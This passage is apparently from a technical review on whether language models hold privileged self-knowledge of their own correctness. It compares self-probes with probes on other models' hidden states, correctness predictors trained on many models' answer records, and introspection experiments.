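On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. With Qwen3-32B included and AUROC averaged over layers, the premium gap on the three factual datasets ranged from −0.012 to 0.002 for Llama, −0.010 to −0.005 for Qwen2.5, and −0.014 to −0.006 for Qwen3-32B. Only Gemma had a positive gap on all three, at about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better. In mathematics, external probes matched or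 beat the self-probes.

### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach and colleagues argue that these ties don't rule out privileged self-knowledge, because the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Averaged over pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions.

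| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 60 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 20 |

Someone who has never seen model A, and predicts that it is right exactly where model B is right, will be correct on 80 of the 100 questions. B's record of right and wrong answers predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.76.

If B's hidden states contain traces of whether B has recalled the fact, an external probe can use these in place of A's traces. It may then perform as well as the self-probe even if both models have private signals.

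To remove this substitute, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model of a pair gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example, these are the 20 questions in the top right and bottom left cells, where B's record predicts A's correctness with 0% accuracy.

The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and filtered only the test questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, an external probe could have learned that A is right exactly when B is wrong, which is 100% accurate on those questions.

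### Results where the models disagree

Self-probes outperformed probes of other models' activations on the disagreement subsets of the factual datasets. The table shows the premium gap, and the observers include Qwen3-32B.

| Target | Mintaka, average over layers | Mintaka, best layer | TriviaQA, average over layers | TriviaQA, best layer | HotpotQA, average over layers | HotpotQA, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
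| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

The gaps averaged across layers are statistically significant for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. When the comparison included only the three smaller models, all nine gaps were significant, and they remained significant with probes that had a hidden layer.

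Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the external probe's remaining error that the self-probe removes:

share closed = (self − external) / (1 − external)

The three smaller models' self-probes do only a little better than chance on these subsets, where a private signal should matter most. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's AUROC is 0.034 higher than the external probe's, which is 6.8% of the gap between the external probe and a perfect score. That gap is therefore about 0.50, so the external probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation for all three models puts their self-probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57, or between 0.53 and 0.59 at the best layer. On the full test sets, Gemma's self-probe had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79.

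The gap is around zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, and keeps growing towards the final layers. This would make sense if the signal comes from recall, because the model has to identify the subject of a question before it can retrieve anything about it.

In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues cut each question down to its names and nouns. The question about Varga would become something like "This text discusses Emil Varga, goalkeeper, and town." They ran the target model on these stripped texts and trained probes to predict whether it would answer the original question correctly. The probes kept about three-quarters of their advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and 54% on Mintaka. A factual self-probe therefore seems to detect mostly how familiar the model is with the things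 mentioned. All models likely share much of that familiarity, since they learn from similar text.

### Does the selection create the gap?

Testing only on questions where two models disagree puts external probes at a disadvantage by construction. In the 100-question example, B's record has an AUROC of 0.76 on all the questions but 0 on the disagreements, while a coin flip has 0.5 on both. An external probe that has learned something about B's recall can therefore score worse on the disagreements than one that has learned nothing.

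A premium gap can therefore appear even if the target's hidden states hold nothing specific to the target. Suppose A's self-probe detects only whether the subject is famous. Fame doesn't separate the questions that only A gets right from those that only B gets right, so the self-probe has an AUROC of 0.50 on the disagreements. The external probe detects fame too, along with a weak signal of whether B recalls the answer. On the disagreements, B is right exactly when A is wrong, so this signal lowers the external probe's AUROC to 0.45. The resulting premium gap of 0.05 is well within the range of the best-layer results, and it comes entirely from the signal about B's recall.

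Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection. Questions on which models disagree tend to be borderline, and hidden states might behave differently on them in a way that favors self-probes. They answer that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lose much more. This is a fair answer to the objection about difficulty, but not to the one about selection, because external probes should also lose more if selection explains the gap. The gap's growth with depth doesn't settle the matter either. If recall builds up through the layers, A's traces build up in A's hidden states and B's in B's, so the external probe's handicap grows along with any real advantage of the self-probe.

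Mathematics provides better evidence because it works as a control. The models disagreed on a larger share of mathematics problems than factual questions, so if selection always produced a gap, it should have appeared there too. On MATH, with subsets of 2,500 to 3,000 problems per pair of the smaller models, the layer-averaged gap was between −0.011 and −0.004. On GSM1K, the external probes were ahead by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layer for the three smaller models, though those subsets had only 142 to 216 problems each.

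The selection penalty therefore applies only if the observer's hidden states contain signs of the observer's own success and the probe has learned to use them. Before a model starts on a mathematics problem, its hidden states may contain few such signs, because the mistakes come later, in the working. At that point, the hidden states mostly reflect how hard the problem is. Villuri and colleagues found something similar when models had to write logical conclusions. Four features of the problem, including its length and the number of premises, predicted success on new logical structures better than any probe that read the hidden states before the answer.

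The factual gap therefore requires model-specific signals in at least some of the hidden states. Either A's signal helps the self-probe, or B's signal hurts the external probe, or both. Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 each served as both target and observer, and the gap appeared whichever of them was the target. It would be odd for each model to hold traces of its own recall only when it was the observer, so the experiment is reasonably good evidence that self-specific signals exist for factual questions. It is poor evidence of how strong they are, because an unknown part of each gap comes from B's signal hurting the external probe.

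A probe on a model not involved in the disagreement would give a cleaner measurement. For example, a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's correctness on the questions where Llama and Qwen disagree. Gemma has no built-in tendency to agree with either model, so selecting these questions wouldn't reverse the relation between its signals and Llama's correctness. The embedding model would also work, because it writes no answers whose correctness could be opposite to Llama's. If Llama's self-probe still predicted better, the advantage would have to come from something in Llama.

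### Observers that read the answer

All these probes read only the question. An observer that also reads the answer can check it against its own knowledge, which gives a larger observer an advantage regardless of which model wrote the answer.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Each detector combined a probe with a small trainable add-on to one of five models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and was trained on that model's own labeled answers. When a detector was tested on the other models' answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, although they also had more trainable parameters. All the detectors were worse at spotting false claims written by larger models, perhaps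 because smaller models often lack the knowledge needed to check them.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran a similar comparison on TriviaQA with three sizes of Qwen3 and with Gemma 3 12B. Their detectors insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and put a linear probe on top. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but they had trained it only on those answers, so the advantage may come from the match between training and test data rather than from self-specific knowledge. For any given model's answers, the best detector was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

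Some tasks don't require any knowledge of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a separate observer model to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. The observer reads the document, the question and the finished answer without generating any text, and a linear probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer contains an unsupported statement. Probes for four observers, trained on about 15,000 labelled answers, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six models. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02, so the probe can also judge answers from commercial models whose hidden states are not available.

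The observer's hidden states were essential here. When Rathmayr and colleagues simply asked the same four observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. It didn't seem to matter that the hidden states belonged to a model other than the writer. Earlier methods that use the writer's own internals have published AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86 on the same benchmark, but they were tested on one writer at a time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. An outsider would be expected to do well at this task, since any careful reader with the document can check whether it supports a statement. The result doesn't carry over to questions that a model answers from memory.

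### A smaller observer

In most of these comparisons, the successful outside model was also the more capable one. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to rule out greater capability as the explanation. Their detectors look for the exact token where an invented passage begins. On text by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, detectors using Gemma 2 2B's activations outperformed those using SmolLM2's own. Because Gemma is the stronger model, they also had SmolLM2 observe text by Mistral 7B, a model about four times its size.

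The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events better than AUROC does. A random detector would score about 0.005.

| Detector design | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
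| BERT with sequence rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The best result with the outside observer, 0.242, is slightly above the best with Mistral's own hidden states, 0.221. This difference could easily disappear in another run, because each design was trained once and the test data contained only 57 tokens that begin an invented passage, out of almost 12,000. Two of the five designs did better with Mistral's own states.

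Mistral's score on its own text may also be lower than it could be. The detectors read only ten components of each model, five attention blocks and five feedforward blocks, chosen because they responded most differently to true and invented text. When Gupta and Buscaldi later tried ten randomly chosen components on SmolLM2, the detectors did as well or better by most measures. If the selection method works no better than chance, it may have missed the most useful parts of Mistral, which has more layers to choose from. The experiment gives no evidence that a model's own activations are better than another model's for detecting where its invented text begins, but it is far too small to show that they are worse.

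### Errors that a model repeats

The stronger case for an outside observer concerns errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares one ordinary answer to each question with 15 random samples. It calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all the samples match it in meaning. For example, a model makes a self-consistent error if it answers "Szeged" all 16 times when Varga came from Pécs. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

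In one test, all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors, and in another they all varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Self-probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Self-probe and a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

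Semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ in meaning, so it was bound to fail on errors chosen because the samples agree. This selection put the other methods at a much smaller disadvantage, if any, but they also did clearly worse on these errors. The signal that the self-probe detects, whatever it is, is weaker when the model is settled on a wrong answer. This agrees with what Orgad and colleagues found for questions on which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

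As a remedy, Tan, Sun and colleagues give the question and the answer to a second model, train a probe on its hidden states, and combine the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × self-probe + λ × probe on the second model

The weight λ is chosen on separate validation data. The reason for using a second model is that it will usually not have the same fixed mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

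On self-consistent errors, the combination helped in every case tested. The second model's size affected how much it contributed to the improvement, as shown by the results for Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, where the self-probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Second model alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
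| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The two small models did slightly worse alone than the self-probe, and the combinations did better than either part. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states may contain information that the small models' states lack, or the gain may simply come from averaging two imperfect scores whose mistakes differ.

The large models did better than the self-probe on their own. Adding the self-probe to Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC by only 0.005, and with Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the self-probe was zero. For these errors, an engineer with access to a much larger model would gain almost nothing by also using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

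The larger models probably do better because they contain more scientific knowledge, not more information about Qwen2.5-7B. If so, using a larger model will help less as the target model becomes more capable, and it won't be an option for the most capable model available.

### When the second model makes the same mistake

A second model also helps less if it has learned the same falsehood. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between the models. Errors matched more often for more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

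This is compatible with the figure of 9.6%, because the two numbers cover different sets of questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama got right. The rates in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cover only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can catch many errors because it gets those questions right, and still be of little use on questions that both models get wrong.

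Shared errors can't always be detected from the models' confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models all answered. All four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be highly confident, averaging about 0.85 and 0.78 respectively. With only 12 such questions, the excess of shared errors over chance was not statistically significant.

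Shared errors also make privileged self-knowledge harder to test. As models become more accurate and their mistakes more alike, one model's correctness better predicts another's, so external probes will tend to perform about as well as self-probes on ordinary test sets, whether or not the models have private signals. There are also fewer questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which are the ones needed to detect a private signal.

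## Predictors trained on the past answers of many models

An outside predictor does not need hidden states if it has a record of how the target model answered earlier questions. A correctness model is trained on records of past answers, each marked right or wrong, to predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers can choose both which model to train and whose answers to train it on, as the swap test requires.

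### Assessors and borrowed confidence

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed that every deployed AI system come with an assessor, a second model trained on the system's test results to predict how it will do on a new input. The assessor gives its estimate before the system runs, which can make running it unnecessary. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a small assessor screened questions for much larger language models and rejected almost half of those they would have got wrong. The assessor's usefulness also depends on how many questions it rejected that the larger models would have answered correctly.

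*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such predictors, defines an assessor as a function that takes a question and returns the probability that a given model will answer it correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) treats P(IK) as a related approach, although P(IK) starts from the target model and an assessor can be any model. People don't seem to be good assessors. The same paper cites Nicholas Carlini's finding that people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

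Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used one model's confidence to score another model's answers, without training anything. Users couldn't see GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so they paired GPT-4's answer to each multiple-choice question with a confidence score from Llama 2 70B. The score was the probability Llama 2 assigned to its own choice, even when GPT-4 had chosen a different answer.

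Over 12 datasets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.646 and Llama 2's probabilities had 0.657. A weighted mix of the two reached 0.699. (The paper's headline figures of 80.5%, 82.1% and 83.4% are areas under the curve of accuracy against coverage. Random scores would get 73.5% on that measure, which is GPT-4's accuracy.)

Most of the gain from mixing came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values in all. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1%, which does little more than order the tied answers, brought the AUROC to 0.692.

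This method works without giving Llama 2 any information about GPT-4, as long as the same questions tend to be hard for both models. The correlation between GPT-4's correctness and the surrogate's was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B, and the larger model was the better surrogate. The result provides little evidence about self-knowledge, because it compares GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's token probabilities. On Llama 2's own answers, its token probabilities reached 0.738 and its stated confidence only 0.548, so GPT-4's hidden token probabilities might well have beaten Llama 2's.

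### Building a correctness model

Xiao and colleagues trained their predictors on marked answers, mainly to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They built each one in four steps:

1. The target model answers the questions in its own words, using about 200 tokens on average.
2. Another language model, which has the reference answers, marks each response right or wrong.
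3. Each question, response and mark becomes one entry in the target's record.
4. A language model learns from about 10,000 entries to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether the named target's response is correct.

The probability of "yes" is the correctness estimate. The researchers tested each predictor on about 3,500 further questions. They held out the same questions for every target model, so no predictor was trained on another model's answers to the test questions.

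Calibration depended on how often training updated the predictor's weights. With an update after every entry, the predictor judged 81.0% of the answers correctly but had a calibration error of 0.146. With an update after every 16 entries, accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.2%, and the calibration error fell to 0.025. Xiao and colleagues used the second setting.

### The swap with and without the answer

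In the swap test, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned from both models' records. They have the same number of layers and the same hidden state size, so the fine-tuning method should work about equally well on both.

| Target | Evidence | Accuracy, Qwen predicts | Accuracy, Llama predicts | AUROC, Qwen predicts | AUROC, Llama predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Question and response | 84.6% | 84.4% | 0.838 | 0.784 |
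| Llama | Question and response | 84.4% | 80.7% | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Question only | 83.1% | 82.8% | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama | Question only | 78.2% | 77.6% | 0.753 | 0.747 |

When the response was visible, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it can answer more of the questions correctly itself. Qwen scores 83.5% on MMLU, against 78.3% for Llama. Hiding the response removed most of Qwen's advantage in predicting correctness.

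Without seeing the response, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues give this near-tie as their main example of models lacking self-knowledge. But the two figures provide almost no evidence about self-knowledge, because Llama is right about 78% of the time and a predictor that always answered "yes" would have scored the same. The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen led Llama by 0.031 when predicting the correctness of Qwen's answers, but by only 0.006 on Llama's.

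Averaging within each pair of models removes the effect of one being a better predictor in general. The table below gives these averages for every pair with published AUROCs for all four combinations.

| Pair | Evidence | Predicting itself | Predicting the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question only | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question only | 0.729 | 0.720 |
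| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question only | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and response | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and response | 0.783 | 0.797 |

In all three question-only pairs, self-prediction has the higher AUROC, by 0.005 to 0.013. Chance can move a single AUROC by about 0.01 in a test of this size, so the differences are compatible with a small self-specific signal or with none. They fit the paper's wording, "little to no" privileged information, better than a claim of none.

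When the response was visible, the models were slightly worse at judging their own answers. A likely reason is that a model accepts its own persistent mistakes, which another model may not share.

The researchers also ran a version without fine-tuning, in which each of five smaller models judged all five. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every target. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another.

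Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), where Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Their predictors saw the answers, so Mistral may simply have been more knowledgeable. The more recent *Would this change your answer?* avoids that problem by testing predictions of a model's behaviour instead of its correctness. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and each predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did.

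### Learning from eight records at once

If the predictor doesn't have to be the target, one predictor can serve many targets. Xiao and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared this general model with eight specific ones, each a Qwen3-8B trained on one target's record. The AUROCs below are for MMLU with the response visible.

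| Target | Specific model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 |
| Average of all eight | 0.825 | 0.866 |

The general model was better for all eight targets. It also did better on Spider, where the target must turn a question into a database query.

Some of the general model's lead comes from its longer training. It trained on eight times as many entries as each specific model, for about eight times as many steps. When both kinds of model could train until they stopped improving, the specific model for Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.894 and the general one 0.912. This narrowed the gap from 0.033 to 0.018, so other models' mistakes still seem to help in predicting Llama's.

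Llama3-70B had an AUROC of only 0.584 when simply asked whether its answers were right, and 0.788 after training on the record of its own past answers. The general model, with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 0.849 when predicting Llama3-70B's correctness.

Xiao and colleagues also used these scores for abstention. They report that, at a selective risk of 5%, the general model allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own untrained confidence and 10.8% more than a specific model. They don't state whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If the baseline answered 20% of the questions, 30% more could mean 50% or 26%. The second comparison is fairer because the untrained confidence ranked answers barely better than chance.

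### New models and new questions

The general model also worked on models whose records it had never seen. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specific model trained on Phi's own record. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.876. The Phi result is stronger evidence that the general model's skill transfers to new models, because the eight models whose records it was trained on include a close relative of Qwen3-32B but none of Phi-3-mini.

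The general model trained on MMLU transferred less well to a new set of questions, TriviaQA, where it judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific model trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| General model trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same, recalibrated | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The general model ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Recalibrating on 5% of the new data fixed most of this. The correctness probes described earlier often lost their ranking ability too when the dataset changed. The general model may have kept its ranking ability because a language model can use its own knowledge to check a trivia answer, even if it was trained to predict correctness on other subjects.

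Training on MMLU and TriviaQA together raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B a little on both, though calibration error on TriviaQA was slightly higher (0.046) than for a general model trained only on TriviaQA (0.029). In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on several tasks improved stated confidence more broadly than fine-tuning on one, but transfer between different kinds of confidence task was limited.

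### Where the skill comes from

Xiao and colleagues removed evidence in stages to find out what the predictors rely on, using Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions as the target.

| Evidence | Accuracy, specific | Accuracy, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70.4% | 72.0% | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.810 | 0.852 |
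| Question and full response | 79.2% | 82.0% | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The predictor gets much of its skill from the question alone. Without the answer, it can only learn which kinds of question the target tends to get wrong. The general model does this better than the specific one, which suggests that language models fail on many of the same kinds of question.

Seeing the chosen letter lets the predictor use its own knowledge of the subject. The letter added about 7 points of accuracy for the general model and 4 for the specific one, and the researchers conclude that ways of applying this knowledge transfer especially well between targets. The AUROCs don't support that conclusion, because the letter raised them by nearly the same amount, 0.071 for the general model and 0.075 for the specific one.

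Including the rest of the response raises AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing and elaboration, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than a bare "4". Phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the responses to mathematics questions often contained more than 1,000 tokens of working, in which a predictor could detect mistakes.

Removing the target's name from the training prompts had surprisingly little effect on the general model given only the letter. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what it had learned about ranking answers evidently applied to language models in general.

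Kapoor and colleagues distinguish two of these sources with a story about Alice, who dabbles in many languages. A friend who speaks only English keeps a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each one. When Alice speaks, the friend can recognise the language and look up her error rate without understanding a word. The friend could instead learn the languages and notice the mistakes.

They tested which of these their predictors did by keeping the marks in the training data but replacing the target's real answers with wrong options. A predictor that used only the spreadsheet method wouldn't be affected. Theirs got clearly worse but still did about as well as a probe. So the spreadsheet method accounts for much of their accuracy, but the best predictors also judge the answer.

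### Track record and present state

The spreadsheet contains a model's track record but gives no access to its current state. Suppose Llama has answered 20% of past questions about obscure footballers correctly. Anyone with that record can estimate a 0.2 probability that Llama will answer the question about Emil Varga correctly. If Llama happens to have retained Varga's home town, this might be detectable from its hidden states on this question, but not from its record on other questions.

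Nor can the record alone separate two attempts at the same question, if Llama answers "Szeged" once and "Pécs" the next time.

A track record also goes out of date. If a developer retrains Llama on more sports pages, a predictor that relies on the old record will underestimate Llama's accuracy on questions about footballers until someone collects new answers. Hidden states come from whichever version is running, although a probe fitted to the old version may give wrong estimates for the new one.

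A language model normally starts each task with no memory of how its earlier answers turned out, so even to predict its own correctness, it needs someone to supply its track record, just as an outside model does. This can be done through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five graded answers by Gemma 3 27B to similar questions before asking it to judge a new answer, and its AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B got no benefit from the same examples.

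### What the swap could miss

The self-predictor in the swap is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answered, and it never receives the hidden states from the original run. It reads the question again inside a prompt about whether Llama3-70B will respond correctly. The copy has nearly the same memory, so it could try to recall the answer again and base its prediction on the result, but the training doesn't require this. Learning which topics the model tends to get wrong may be easier.

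The training was also short, with one pass through the record. In the experiment on longer training, the specific model for Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.857 to 0.894. That is about three times the largest self-advantage in the question-only swaps, so those predictors may have had a good deal left to learn. (The longer run used full responses, and the room for improvement with the question alone could be smaller.)

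There is some evidence that fine-tuning can improve predictions of correctness. Kapoor and colleagues found that fine-tuned predictors did much better on open-ended questions than probes on frozen hidden states, which did no better than classifiers built on general-purpose text embeddings. But a predictor can improve just by making better use of signals shared across models, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning also uses signals specific to the model itself.

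A stronger reply is that probes produce much the same tie. Ashuach and colleagues used probes to read the hidden states directly and still found no consistent advantage for the self-probe on full test sets. So fine-tuning probably isn't missing a large signal that a linear probe would detect on the average question.

Ashuach and colleagues say that agreement between models could explain the result of Xiao and colleagues, since the swap averages over all the questions instead of isolating those on which models differ. The swap also averages over subjects. MMLU mixes recall questions with ones that need calculation, and self-probes had a lead only on recall, so even a real advantage on recall would shrink in the total.

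*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies how well models predict their own behaviour, offers a way to ask how much there was to find in the first place:

knowable self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between how often the target shows each behaviour and the average for other models. The noise ceiling c is the highest correlation the measurements allow. If r is 0.80 and c is 0.95, the share is about 29%. Even a perfect self-predictor could improve on the other models' average only within that 29%. The true limit may be lower, because a model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks.

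Nobody has published this figure for the MMLU swap. If the share is low, self-knowledge could add little and the near-tie is unremarkable, but if it is high, the near-tie is evidence that the self-predictors missed information they could have used.

In the 2022 swap between two models trained to estimate P(IK), only one model had an advantage in predicting itself. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the comparison using only the questions on which the two models differed. If averaging over all questions had hidden a large self-specific signal, that signal should have appeared in this subset.

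## Whether stated confidence is specific to the model that states it

A model's stated confidence can help predict whether its answer is right without depending on anything particular to that model. Kumaran and colleagues showed that stated confidence contains an evaluation of the answer that the token probabilities don't capture, but another model might evaluate the answer in the same way. Researchers have to compare models to find out whether it would. The first comparisons examined models' behaviour instead of their correctness, and the results conflict.

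### Models that predict their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own replies. A typical question asks what the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt would be. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. A 70-billion-parameter Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

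The advantage had limits. Models often failed to predict features of their own long replies, and they were no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out its reply internally and then identifying the feature it was asked about. That would explain the failures on long replies, which are too long to work out before writing anything. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would be a form of privileged access, but they would not call it introspection, which they define more strictly.

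Self-simulation would be of limited help in estimating correctness. If Llama predicts that it would answer "Szeged" to the question about Emil Varga, it still has to estimate whether "Szeged" is right, using only the memory that produced that answer. The simulation could help if it also showed that "Pécs" was a close second, since a model is more likely to be wrong when its top two answers are almost equally probable. When Xiao and colleagues ran the swap on correctness, models that weren't shown the answer had little or no advantage in predicting their own correctness.

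### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A second model may predict the first one badly simply because the two are very different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore accounted for the similarity between models. The study used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

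The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The prompted measure compares the probabilities of the model's possible replies when it is asked which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

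The models showed no such advantage. On 294 sentence pairs over which the models disagreed, a model's prompted answers matched its own direct preferences no better than those of a near-twin or of another model in its family. The match was significantly worse only with unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result. Some of its texts were random strings of words, on which the models couldn't agree merely by knowing the right answer.

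Song and colleagues suggest that the earlier positive result may have come from the fine-tuning, or from differences between the models unrelated to introspection. But their strictest comparison covered only near-twins from one family, OLMo 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The correlations were also weak, which made any self-advantage harder to detect.

Neither experiment tested correctness. To meet the standard of Song and colleagues, a model's confidence would have to track its own mistakes better than those of a nearly identical model. That is a good test of introspection, but it is stricter than most users need. Someone choosing between a model's own confidence score and one from an unrelated model only needs to know whether the model's own score better predicts its mistakes, whatever the reason.

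### One scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, directly tested whether stated confidence about correctness reflects a capacity that is specific to each model and doesn't require attempting the task. They tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered facts, academic subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics.

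For most of the benchmarks, the researchers withheld helpful material. SQuAD normally asks about a supplied Wikipedia passage, so removing the passage turned it into a test of general knowledge. They also removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and the worked solutions from the mathematics problems. They then asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without the material. In a second version, they told the model that it had answered correctly with the material and asked whether it could have done so without it.

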